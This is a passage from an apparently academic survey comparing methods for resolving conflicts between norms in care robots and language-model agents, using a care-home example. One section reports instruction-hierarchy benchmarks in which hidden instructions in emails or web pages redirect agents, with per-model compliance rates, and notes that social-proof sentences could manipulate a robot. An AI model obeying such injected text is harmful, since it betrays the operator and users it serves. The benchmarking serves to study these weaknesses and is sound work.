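The fall rule also fails when the person cannot answer. An unconscious person does not assent, so for four minutes the original rule forbids the robot to call for help, and after that nothing requires it to call. Comparing rules in pairs would not reveal this fault, because it involves only one rule. The other tool can find it as an over-restriction, but only if someone has specified that the robot must be able to summon help for an unresponsive person.

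The repaired exception applies only if the user is responsive and does not assent. The robot therefore needs a new ability to check responsiveness, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the user responds. This helps unconscious users, but not someone who has hit their head and says "no" in confusion. The robot may also mistake a groan for an answer. ALMI's users have cognitive impairments, so its designers can't safely assume these cases are rare.

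A robot's design can break its rules even when the rules are good. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which the robot finishes what it is doing before it responds to an emergency. A checking program compared a model of this design with the fall rule and found a sequence of events in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients. The robot took more than four minutes to abandon the task and obtain the user's assent.

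### Enforcing the rules while the robot works

De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules for their rehabilitation robot, which helps patients with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet. As in the Pac-Man experiments, a separate program enforces the rules, so staff can replace them without changing the rest of the software. The program overrides the robot's planned tasks when necessary.

The researchers tested the program on 750 simulated situations with randomly chosen conditions, and it selected the expected action every time. The average delay was 76 milliseconds, too short for a patient to notice. In another test, with up to 60 artificial rules and 1,200 clauses, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. Evaluation took about 15 milliseconds for a set about as large as a published one with 39 rules. Troquard and colleagues proved that working out what follows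 from SLEEC rules is very hard in the worst case, but current rule sets are small enough that this doesn't matter.

The simulation supplied the conditions directly, so the robot never had to judge whether a patient was tired or in pain. The researchers demonstrated only the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, and that prototype did not yet handle time limits.

The expected actions also came from the rules, so the test could not reveal a bad rule. One of the nine rules covers a patient who wants privacy in a room that is too warm. As printed, the robot should ask for permission to keep the door open, unless it has not asked, in which case it should do nothing. A robot that followed this literally would ask only if it had already asked. The "not" is probably a mistake, but a program that followed the printed rule exactly would pass every test.

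### Degrees of dress and distress

The curtain rule treats "dressed" and "highly distressed" as yes-or-no conditions. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) instead uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1.

To define what counts as dressed, the user gives each kind of garment a value and sets a threshold for the total. In the example, a top has the value 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5 and a dress 1, and the threshold is 0.8. A top and trousers add up to 0.9, so a user wearing them counts as dressed. A user wearing only a sock (0.12) and a hat (0.11) does not. Only the highest value in each category counts, so extra pairs of socks make no difference.

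For distress, the robot uses the person's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. Each reading counts as low, medium or high to some degree, and age is treated similarly. The robot then applies rules such as "if the person is old and all three readings are high, distress is high". A rule applies only as far as its least satisfied condition does. The overall score is a weighted average:

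distress = (D₁w₁ + D₂w₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here Dᵢ is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, depending on whether rule i indicates low, medium or high distress, and wᵢ is the degree to which the rule applies. In the paper's one worked example, the score is 0.635, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains even though the user is undressed.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. If only rules for medium and high distress apply, a score of 0.635 means that the medium ones have more weight (0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635). With a threshold of 0.65, halfway between the values for medium and high, the curtains would stay closed. Someone also has to choose a distress level for each of the 81 combinations of age group and readings. A fever could also raise a calm person's score.

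Fuzzy logic still leaves a sharp boundary, because a slightly faster pulse can open the curtains. But it makes the boundary a number that people can see and dispute, and it lets users decide for themselves what counts as dressed. Assadi and Inverardi leave out the arithmetic behind their example and have not tested the method on a robot.

### Whether the exceptions ever end

Handling the case of an unconscious user required a new condition in the fall rule and a new ability for the robot. Each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of possible situations, so ten conditions give 1,024. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell when a set of rules is sufficient.

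When no exception applies, the robot follows the default, even in a situation nobody foresaw. If a dressed user asks it to open the curtains while a roommate is changing, the curtain rule requires the robot to open them. The checking tools would not find this gap unless someone had already thought of roommates.

An exception can refer to people's preferences, so the system doesn't need a new exception for each person. Troquard and colleagues describe a public office that calls customers by ticket number. Ana has ticket 3 and has agreed to let blind people go first. Luc, who is blind and has accepted such offers, has ticket 5. The system calls Luc before Ana and thanks her. The same exception works for any other pair of customers who have made these choices.

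One advantage of the method is that people can read, debate and check each exception. De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four experts about their rules and, in response, added a new rule and made several changes. The experts disagreed about why the robot should withhold a patient's data without consent. One saw this as a legal requirement and two thought it protected the patient's autonomy, but they could still accept the same rule. It is hard to imagine a similar discussion about whether an injury should have a weight of 40,000. But all four experts were academics who had published on SLEEC rules, and patients or nurses might have raised different objections.

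Readable rules make it easier to see what a robot would have to be able to detect, although they do not cover situations that nobody foresaw. Calinescu and colleagues regard cancelling a project as a good outcome if the stakeholders cannot agree on the rules, or if the robot cannot have the abilities the rules require. By that standard, a robot should not be used in a home if it cannot tell an unconscious person from one who is refusing help.

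## Ranked rules stated in words: language-model agents

People can read a SLEEC rule, but a programmer still has to connect its conditions to the robot's sensors and its duties to the robot's actions. An operator who builds an agent on a large language model can skip much of that work, because the model takes its rules as text. For example, a hotel might write "Never quote room rates" in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation. A guest might then ask for the price of the cheapest double room.

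Developers train language models to put the system prompt above the user's messages, and the user's messages above any text the agent finds with its tools, such as emails and web pages. Researchers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy. It resembles a strict order, because the hotel's rule comes first and the guest's wishes decide among the replies that comply with it. Unlike the planners for the merchant and the self-driving cars, however, a language model has no solver that calculates its choices from the ranking. Markers in the text usually show which words came from the hotel and which from the guest, and the model has learned from examples to treat them differently, but it isn't guaranteed to do so.

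### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, sets out whose instructions should take priority. In the October 2026 version, OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The company said, "Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation of this approach."

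In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers this chain of command fundamentally unchanged from earlier versions. Its absolute rules are the "root-level" ones, which can come only from the Spec itself. Users can override a user-level principle by explicitly saying so, and can override a guideline by implication alone.

The chain therefore differs from a plain ranking of issuers, like the one among O'Reilly's three officers. OpenAI outranks the user, but the user can override much of what OpenAI has written. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the document, described most of it as guidelines that users and developers can override. In defeasible logic, a root-level rule is strict, and a guideline is a defeasible rule that almost any instruction defeats.

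Whether a lower priority only breaks ties depends on the kind of rule above it. "Never quote room rates" is a yes-or-no rule, so all replies that leave out the price tie on it. The agent can then use the guest's request to choose between describing the rooms and offering to call the front desk. Harm comes in degrees, so under a strict order even a tiny difference in risk would again override every lower priority. OpenAI instead wants models to respect firm safety boundaries and to account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions. The boundaries are hard constraints, and models seem to be expected to weigh the consequences without numerical weights.

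Among the examples from the new version that Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes, one involves a user who has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate fondant. The model should ask one question and place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model should not ask anything. The designers of a care robot would have written "unless" clauses for these cases, but OpenAI expects the model to infer the exceptions from the instruction's purpose.

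In another example, a user wants a $150 airline change fee waived by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers supported by more than one sufficient reason, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. The complaint applies here, since inventing a death would be dishonest and would also cheat the airline.

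Community norms enter the Spec mainly as defaults, including one OpenAI added in October on following relevant social norms. One of Clubic's examples shows what such a norm might require. A user who mentioned a pregnancy in a separate conversation asks the model to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. The email should mention only dietary restrictions, even though the user never asked the model to keep the pregnancy private. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling side effects is now a user-level principle, so on Mowshowitz's account of the levels, a user can explicitly waive it.

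In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI defends the chain of command even when some people disagree with the result. It argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason to leave most decisions to developers and users, but it doesn't apply to the root-level rules, where OpenAI makes moral judgments on everyone's behalf.

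CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) notes that Anthropic also guides its models with a written document, which it calls a constitution. CNA also reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec.

### Tests of the order

In 2025, Yilin Geng and colleagues gave language models pairs of instructions that no answer could satisfy. For example, the system prompt asked for at least ten sentences and the user asked for fewer than five. According to Zeng's *Who is In Charge?* (2025), the models often ignored the system prompt. They were much more likely to obey the instruction from the source with higher social standing when both instructions were in the user's message. Such sources included a chief executive rather than an intern, *Nature* rather than a personal blog, and a majority rather than a minority.

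Zeng then examined the inner workings of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, by estimating how much each instruction in an enlarged set of 120,000 prompts contributed to the first word of the answer. The system prompt's instruction contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of prompts. An instruction presented as having majority support contributed at least as much as the competing instruction in 71%. These figures measure influence on the first word rather than how often the model obeyed, but they are consistent with the earlier finding.

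The social cues in these tests are sentences in a prompt, such as "Over 90% of professionals in a recent industry survey reported doing this." Anyone can type such a sentence, whereas community norms depend on what people in the setting expect and do. A model that obeys these cues may therefore be no better at respecting what people around it expect. It is also easier to manipulate, since a visitor could tell a care robot that all the nurses let people into the pharmacy.

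A model may disobey the system prompt because it has trouble following the instruction or because it tends to give one kind of answer. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) controlled for both in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to reply in the data format JSON or in plain prose, and tested every pair in both directions. Without a conflict, all eight models followed the instructions at least 94% of the time. When the instructions conflicted, the models followed the system prompt in 10% to 96% of answers, depending on the model.

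The researchers also put both instructions in the user's message, to test whether models follow an instruction more often when it is in the system prompt. Three models did, and the effect was largest in Gemma-4-31B, where compliance rose by 45 percentage points. Placement made almost no difference for two models. One of these, Gemma-3-27B, has no separate place for a system prompt, so its software adds the operator's text to the user's message. The other three models followed an instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

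Llama-3.1-8B was the least compliant of the eight models, but a simple classifier could predict from its internal activity which instruction it would follow. The classifier was 97% accurate, compared with 80% for one given only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts. Adding a suitable signal to this activity raised the model's compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53% on four kinds of conflict, which is still far from reliable. The tests covered only format, wording and style, so they don't show how the models would treat a rule about safety or privacy.

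McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested a wider range of rules in *IH-BENCHMARK*. They ran 2,688 scenarios five times on each of 32 model configurations. In some scenarios, the system prompt conflicted with the user's instructions. In others, an email, web page or other tool result contained a hidden instruction to carry out the user's task differently. The table shows how often five of the models followed the higher-ranking instruction.

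| Model | System prompt over user | User over tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

GPT 5.4 had the best overall score, 97.8%, and Qwen 3 235B the worst, 32.9%. GPT 5.4 still got about one conflict in 45 wrong, whereas a correct solver for a strict order would get none wrong. A model can also do well against users but not against hidden instructions, as Grok 4.20 did. This matters for a robot that reads notes and labels, because anyone could leave a note containing instructions.

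How often models followed a rule depended heavily on the kind of rule. They kept to permitted topics and opinions in 93.8% of conflicts with users. They obeyed a ban on one particular tool in 89.5% of conflicts, but a ban on all tools in only 53.2%. Perhaps a complete ban is harder to obey because it leaves the model no way to do what the user asked.

The wording of a rule also affected compliance, whereas in a rulebook or a superiority relation only the rule's rank counts. When the researchers reinforced a rule in the system prompt, for instance by telling the model to ignore attempts to override it, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. When they also prescribed the exact refusal the model had to give, the average fell to 85.0%, partly because the model had to get the refusal right as well as obey the rule.

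### Household rules, stated and unstated

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in charge of a simulated household robot that has to act on its rules as well as talk about them. The robot can speak, fetch things, knock on doors and operate devices. Of the 750 scored episodes, 100 are about a Korean family celebrating the Lunar New Year, and the robot receives the family's customs in writing. Six recent commercial models passed between 77% and 87% of these 100 episodes. The older GPT-4o passed 37%, and the weakest open model passed 27%.

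A model might pass just because it already knows Korean customs, so the researchers reversed the rules in 11 episodes. For example, the robot had to serve children before elders. Seven models had passed these episodes 57 times in total under the original rules, and they passed in 56 of those 57 cases when the rules were reversed. Current models can follow an explicit household rule even when it contradicts what they expect.

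The same six commercial models did worse, at 62% to 77%, in episodes where several people had different knowledge or competing wishes. In the safety episodes, the most common failure was to tackle an emergency beyond the robot's abilities without fetching a responsible adult. Kim and colleagues designed every episode to have one appropriate outcome. In one, Theo asks the robot to keep a surprise slideshow secret from Aria, who then asks about it. The robot must not reveal the secret, hint at it or lie, and it can meet all three requirements by declining to answer. The benchmark therefore tests whether a robot can find the option that satisfies every norm. It doesn't test which norm the robot gives up when no such option exists.

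Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, tested whether models notice unwritten norms without a reminder. They built 550 simulated scenes in which an agent can reach its goal either politely or rudely, for example by using the crossing or by cutting across the road. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each planned the actions for every scene, under three levels of guidance:

| Guidance | Norm followed | Norm followed and goal reached |
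|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| A general category, such as traffic rules | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| The specific rule | 63.8% | 50.6% |

Without guidance, the agents reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, often by breaking the norm. They never washed a used dish unprompted, and they stayed out of private rooms in only 0.7% of the relevant trials. Once they had the rule, they stayed out of private rooms in 71.3% of those trials.

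The main difficulty seems to be noticing what matters in the scene. Gemini 3 Pro's compliance rose from 21.6% to 67.1% when it received a description of the relevant objects and people that mentioned no norm. Giving it five general norms from a large database raised compliance only to 24.5%. OpenAI's default about social norms is even less specific than a category such as traffic rules, so it probably won't be enough by itself, and an operator who cares about a community norm should write it down.

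However, writing a norm down does not settle how much weight it has against the goal. As the guidance became more specific, the agents overlooked fewer norms but more often sacrificed the norm or the goal for the other. The share of trials with such a sacrifice rose from 6.8% to 21.9%, although every scene had a solution that satisfied both.

### Springdrift: a calculus around a language model

One response to these failures is to do the ranking in an ordinary program instead of the language model. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) does this for an agent that runs continuously, remembers earlier work and handles email. The operator writes a list of norms that the agent cannot change while it is running. Each norm has one of 14 priority levels and a strength ("required", "ought" or "indifferent"), and is marked as possible or impossible to comply with.

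Brady lists 11 of the levels. From the top, they are ethical, legal, prudential, social-political, physical safety, environmental, community, professional ethics, economic, etiquette and operational. The program compares each norm behind a request with each of the operator's norms:

1. A norm that the agent cannot comply with drops out, as does an indifferent one.
2. A required ethical norm on the operator's list always prevails.
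3. Otherwise, the norm on the higher level wins.
4. On the same level, the stronger norm wins.
5. If none of this settles the matter, both norms stand.

Eight further rules turn the results into a verdict of "go ahead", "revise" or "refuse". The program also records which rules it applied, so the operator can trace every verdict.

As in any strict order, a norm's level matters more than its strength, so a mere "ought" about the environment outranks a requirement of professional ethics. A norm's rank also depends heavily on how the operator classifies it. Keeping quiet during rest hours would outrank professional ethics if classified as a community norm, but not if classified as etiquette.

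The calculus applies only after the program computes a weighted score. A language model first rates an outgoing message on several features, according to how far it departs from what the operator wants on each. The program multiplies each rating by the feature's importance, adds up the results and divides the sum by the highest possible total. A message that scores below 0.35 normally goes out without further checks.

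This first step can hide a serious fault. In one of Brady's examples, a report has eight features, each with an importance and a rating of up to 5. If the report gave no sources for its claims but was otherwise perfect, it would score 5 × 5 / 200 = 0.125 and be sent. Adding more features on which a message does well lowers its score further. The ranking therefore protects the top norms only in cases that a language model has already flagged.

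Brady tested the calculus on all 84 combinations of level, strength and possibility, which form 7,056 pairs. Each pair always got the same definite answer, and strengthening a norm never weakened its position. But these norms had no content, so the test could not show whether the program detects when two norms conflict.

In the published counts, half of the 84 norms are impossible to comply with, so three quarters of the pairs contain at least one such norm. Yet the rule that removes these norms applied to exactly half of the pairs. This suggests that the program checks only one side of each pair, and that an impossible norm on the other side can still be chosen.

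Brady's two worked examples are also inconsistent with each other. In the first, someone asks the agent to send a client an unreviewed report without the operator's approval. A legal norm outranks the request, and the agent refuses. In the second, someone asks it to research European AI regulation. The legal norm outranks this request too, but the agent goes ahead, because Brady now applies the refusal rule only when a request overrides a legal norm. On that reading, the rule would not have blocked the report. In practice, a harmless request would rarely reach the calculus, because its score would be too low.

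The agent ran for 23 days with a single operator. Its safety checks made 4,835 decisions and asked for a revision or refused in 37% of them. Brady attributes this high rate to continuing development. Brady also acknowledges that the test of pairs establishes formal properties of the calculus but does not show whether the calculus makes the agent safer.

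## One care-home conflict put to every method

The care-home robot has heard a wordless call from behind a closed door during rest hours. It must not enter uninvited (H), must respond to distress (D) and must keep quiet (Q). Several of the methods need a violation measure for each norm, so suppose the designer scores the robot's three options from 0 to 1 as follows:

| Option | H: uninvited entry | D: ignored distress | Q: noise |
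|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the room | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Call staff from the door | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Move on | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Calling scores 0.3 on D because the resident has to wait for someone to arrive. The numbers are invented, and a nurse might choose others. The result of each option is treated as certain.

### Strict orders and weights

The strict order H, D, Q first rules out entering, the only option that violates H. Calling then beats moving on, 0.3 to 1, on D, so the robot calls staff. The order H, Q, D also rules out entering first, but it then compares the other two options on noise. Moving on is quieter, so the robot moves on and leaves the resident without help.

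These two orders differ only in how they rank two community norms. An operator who puts house rules above community norms therefore still has to rank those two norms to determine whether the robot helps.

The three norms can be ranked in six orders. The robot enters under the three orders that rank D above H. It moves on under (H, Q, D) and (Q, H, D), and calls staff only under (H, D, Q).

With weights of 10 for H, 20 for D and 1 for Q, the costs are:

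- Enter: 10 × 1 = 10
- Call staff: 20 × 0.3 + 1 × 1 = 7
- Move on: 20 × 1 = 20

The robot calls staff. If calling counts as a response, each option breaks exactly one norm, so a supervisor that only counted broken norms, like the one for Pac-Man, could not choose between the options. The robot would then do whatever its task rewards most, which on patrol is probably to move on.

### An empty corridor

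Now suppose no staff are near. Calling hardly helps the resident, so it scores 0.9 on D instead of 0.3. Its penalty rises to 20 × 0.9 + 1 = 19, while the penalty for entering stays at 10, so the robot that uses weights enters.

Under the strict order H, D, Q, entering is ruled out as before, and calling still beats moving on, by 0.9 to 1. So the robot calls to an empty corridor and wakes the neighbours for almost no benefit. Ranking D above H would not fix this, because the robot would then enter even with a nurse a few steps away. No strict order of these three norms makes the robot call when staff are near and enter when they are not.

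The weights don't have to be exact. If the other two weights stay fixed, any weight for H between 7 and 19 gives the same pair of choices, as does any weight for D between 10 and 30. But an operator who raised H to 20, perhaps to show that privacy matters as much as distress, would get the empty-corridor call again.

### Exceptions that someone has to foresee

In defeasible logic, the designer might start with three rules:

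- h: uninvited ⇒ ¬enter
- q: rest hours ⇒ ¬call
- d: distress ⇒ call
- superiority relation: d > q

The robot calls staff because d beats q, and stays outside because no rule opposes h. The rules don't mention whether staff are near, so it does the same in an empty corridor. To make it enter, the designer has to add an exception:

- e: distress, no staff near ⇒ enter
- superiority relation: e > h

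The designer should also limit d to cases where staff are near. Otherwise, the robot will also have a duty to call. If the designer makes that change but leaves out e > h, the robot has no duty to enter, stay out or call, and may continue its patrol.

With "unless" clauses, the same policy needs three rules:

- When a resident is in distress, call staff, unless no staff are near, in which case enter the room.
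- Do not enter a room uninvited, unless a resident is in distress and no staff are near.
- Keep quiet during rest hours, unless a resident is in distress and staff are near.

The exception has to appear in the house rule too, because the order of clauses settles conflicts only within a single rule. If the people writing the rules don't anticipate an empty corridor, the first rule has no "unless" clause and the robot calls out even though no one is there.

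Weights also require foresight from the designer. The weighted robot entered only because its score for calling rose from 0.3 to 0.9, so someone had to link that score to where staff were. If the designer had measured only whether the robot responded, the score would have stayed at 0.3. A broader measure, such as the time until help arrives, would cover staff who are absent, asleep or busy with another emergency, whereas the exception above covers only absent staff. This breadth is an advantage of measures over conditions, provided the robot can estimate the time.

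### What a rulebook leaves open

A rulebook uses the same table but lets the designer leave norms unranked. Suppose H ranks above both D and Q, which are not ranked against each other. Calling and moving on are both better than entering because they don't violate H. Calling does better than moving on under D but worse under Q, so neither is better overall and the robot may do either.

A different gap would be safer. If D ranks above Q and H is unranked against both, calling is better than moving on because it does better on D. Entering is not ranked against either option. So moving on is never among the best options, and the planner has to choose between entering and calling. An operator could rank D above Q in advance and let the nurses on each ward decide where H belongs. In both versions the result is the same with or without staff nearby, because under a rulebook it matters only which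 option does better on a norm, not by how much.

### What each method requires and can explain

| Method | What the operator must supply | What the community can change | What the robot can give as its reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict order | A measure and a rank for every norm | The measures, and the order of its own norms if the operator agrees | The highest norm on which the options differed |
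| Weights | A measure and a weight for every norm | The weights, through surveys or feedback | A comparison of costs, such as 10 against 19 |
| Defeasible rules | Rules, detectable conditions and the pairs that say which rule wins | Single exceptions | The rule that applied and the rule it overrode |
| "Unless" clauses | Complete rules with their exceptions | The wording, before the robot starts work | The clause whose condition was true |
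| Rulebook | A measure for every norm and at least some priorities | The priorities left open | The options it ruled out, and why |
| Rules in words for a language model | A text that states the norms and their order | Its own requests, within the operator's text | A fluent reason, with no calculation to check it against |

The third column depends on the operator's willingness to listen. Malle and colleagues propose a procedure for this, in which researchers first survey the community to build a starting set of norms. People then play a game in which they comment on actions the system proposes for a given setting, and the system revises its norms before anyone deploys the robot. Malle and colleagues also report that people largely agree on how to order words such as "suggested" and "required" by strength. A care home could let residents set weights with such words instead of numbers.

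Violations can also lead to rule changes. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues describe a system that distinguishes kinds of disobedience. It punishes one kind but also logs it as a sign that the rule may need reform. It punishes trolls too, but keeps them out of the reform process. If the weighted robot entered rooms every night because no staff were near, such a log would suggest that rule H needs an exception or that the home needs another nurse at night.

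A comparison of costs explains little to a resident's family unless they know the weights. In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) argue for agents that can justify violating a norm as well as complying with it.

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 people on robots that resolve a norm conflict by violating one of the norms. A justification, which names the norms and values the action upheld, reduced disapproval and restored trust more than an explanation of why the robot acted, even when the person disagreed with the choice.

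The weighted robot could justify its choice from its sums. Of the 19 points for calling, 18 come from D, so it could say that it went in because the resident was in distress and nobody else could help. The strict-order robot can also name a norm, but "I may not enter uninvited" does little to justify shouting down an empty corridor. The finding about disagreement is also a reason for caution, since a good justification may prevent complaints that would have led someone to correct a bad ranking.

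Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025), in *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, recommend balancing automation with user involvement when a robot resolves conflicts. Involving users works for choosing the weights in advance, but not at the door, where the robot has nobody to ask.

### When people think a rule may be broken

Queues are a simple way to study exceptions because almost everyone knows the rule. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, recruited 407 people online and kept 301 after an attention check. Each person read about one queue, at a deli, a bathroom or airport security, and judged whether various people could skip the line. The study covered 25 cases.

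The percentages below are calculated from figures in the study's appendix. Those figures match the published chart only if they are counts of "no" answers. They also fit a sample of about 400 respondents rather than 301, so they probably include people who failed the attention check.

| Queue | Reason for not waiting | Judged acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Deli | Diabetic who urgently needs sugar | 89% |
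| Deli | Dropped a spoon and needs another | 85% |
| Deli | Wants a refill of tap water | 56% |
| Deli | Extremely hungry after a 24-hour medical fast | 31% |
| Deli | Wants to order a sandwich | 21% |
| Bathroom | Needs to throw up immediately | 86% |
| Airport | Flight leaves in 20 minutes | 59% |
| Airport | Flight leaves in 3 hours | 19% |

No simple rule produces these answers. "Never cut in" would make all the percentages low. "Cut in only if you don't want what the others are queuing for" would forbid the diabetic customer from cutting in, since that customer also wants to buy something. Approval comes in degrees and is high when the need is urgent or the delay is trivial.

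Both factors favour calling staff when someone is in distress, because the need may be urgent and a moment's noise disturbs the neighbours only slightly. Under the order H, Q, D, the robot moves on to keep the corridor quiet, which resembles refusing sugar to the diabetic customer.

Awad and colleagues also asked participants how each case affected the people involved, and what would happen if everyone in that situation cut in. Answers to the last question correlated most strongly with the judgments. Among people who judged the same case, those who saw a larger benefit to the person cutting in were not clearly more lenient. This test did not compare one case with another, so need may still matter between cases, as the high approval for the diabetic customer suggests.

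The researchers turned these findings into a formal model, the SEP-net, with three layers. The facts of a scenario determine estimates of how each person fares, and those estimates determine whether breaking the rule is acceptable. Some facts, such as being at an airport, can also affect the verdict directly. For the care home, the estimates might cover how the resident and the neighbours fare, and what would happen if every robot were allowed to enter in such cases. An operator would need new survey data, because judgments about queues don't show how people weigh privacy in a bedroom.

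*When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a related study of 403 people that added a classroom setting and varied the length of the delay, how badly off the person would be if made to wait, and whether cutting in defeated the purpose of the queue. None of the methods above represents a norm's purpose directly. Rule H presumably protects residents' privacy, and a robot that enters to help damages that purpose less than one that enters to look around, but both score 1 on H.

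Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, propose that people sometimes settle such cases by imagining a negotiation and accepting a breach of the rule if everyone affected would have agreed to it. They tested this with a story in which a stranger offers a man called Hank money to damage a neighbour's property, for example by painting the house blue. Each of the 360 participants saw one of five offers, from $100 to $1 million, and ten kinds of damage. In a sixth version, Hank had to do the damage to save his son's life. Another 100 people estimated how much a homeowner would demand to allow each kind of damage.

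Approval rose with the size of the offer and fell with the compensation a homeowner would demand. A robot that only added up costs and benefits would show the same pattern, so these judgments alone don't prove that people imagine a negotiation. About 60% of participants rejected every request they saw, as if property rights were a hard constraint. Approval rarely passed 50% unless the son's life was at stake.

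In the empty corridor, imagining a negotiation favours entering, because Rule H protects the resident and a resident in distress would probably agree to let the robot in. The people who rejected every request offer only weak support for the strict order that keeps the robot outside, since most of them were judging damage done for money. The exception for the son's life suggests that fewer people would hold to a rule in an emergency.

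### What people expect of robots

People may judge a robot differently from a person. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments in which 316 people considered a choice between letting four people die and taking an action that saves them but kills one other person. Participants expected the sacrifice more strongly from a robot than from a human, and blamed the robot more for not making it. Scheutz and Malle report that 71% of people in the first experiment found the sacrifice permissible.

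In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (2021), Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz compared American and Japanese participants. The two groups differed somewhat in which norms they applied to robots, but both gave more blame to robots that failed to intervene in a moral dilemma. These results count against moving on, but they give less guidance on whether to enter or call, because both are ways of intervening. The dilemmas were matters of life and death, whereas a cry in a care home may mean only that someone has dropped a glass.

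In *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, Wächter and Lindner (2018) compared the blame people gave for a robot's choices with the choices that several ethical theories recommend. Across the dilemmas, people blamed a utilitarian robot, which picks the best total outcome, the most, especially in everyday ones. Wächter and Lindner therefore suggest that everyday dilemmas may call for rules or values instead of adding up harms.

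This is evidence against using weights as a general method, but not clearly against the choices they lead to in the care home. With the exception in place, the defeasible rules and the "unless" clauses lead to the same two actions as the weights. If Wächter and Lindner are right, an operator might use weights to find the cases that need an exception and then write those exceptions as rules.

Another study by Malle and colleagues, from their work on teaching norms, suggests which norm bystanders will think of first. They showed 100 people pictures of settings with lists of actions, and asked some which actions people are supposed to perform there and others which are forbidden. Participants recognised a setting's own prescriptions almost unanimously, and faster than its prohibitions. In the care home, D is a prescription and H is a prohibition, so witnesses may notice a failure to respond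 sooner than an uninvited entry, though speed of recognition doesn't measure importance.

How much people agree on how to resolve a conflict depends heavily on which cases researchers keep. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about short videos in which norms conflict. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, so helping conflicts with keeping a safe distance. The preferred action is to reach dry ground first. People chose both the expected action and the reason for it 92.4% of the time, compared with 53.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model tested. Newer models have long since overtaken it. But the researchers had rejected 58.3% of the initial material and had two people check each remaining question, so the high human score partly reflects this selection.

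In *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026), Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues found much less agreement. They gave 210 people short descriptions of a robot receiving an ambiguous instruction, such as "hand me the spatula" with clean and dirty spatulas in view, and asked which object the speaker meant. Where a single norm applied, between 37.1% and 64.7% of answers picked only the object that the norm favoured. In the two kinds of norm conflict, 37.0% and 31.1% did. One kind required the robot to choose between clearing up a hazard and dealing with dirty items.

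These figures come from only eight questions about conflicts, and many other participants picked the expected object along with a second one. Still, the researchers kept only questions where the expected object won or tied the vote, so agreement across all their questions was probably lower. An operator who ranks D above Q on the community's behalf should therefore ask the residents first, and expect some to want the quiet.

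## Where a fixed order gives perverse results, and how it can be repaired

A fixed order of norms gives a perverse result when the people who set the order would reject the robot's choice if they saw the case. A choice that only looks odd to an outsider doesn't count, because the operator may have wanted it. For example, under the order H, D, Q (no uninvited entry, then responding to distress, then quiet), the care-home robot calls out in an empty corridor and wakes the neighbours for almost no benefit. Small differences, small probabilities and changes of context can all cause such results.

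### Small differences

Suppose the robot can call staff in its normal voice or at full volume, and full volume brings a nurse one second sooner. The robot shouts under the order H, D, Q because the shorter wait violates D less.

In a strict order, a lower norm counts only between options that tie on every higher norm. When violations come in degrees, as waiting times do, options almost never tie exactly, so a trivial gain on a higher norm outweighs any loss on the lower ones. An operator who ranks distress above quiet wants to keep residents from being left without help, not to shorten a wait by one second.

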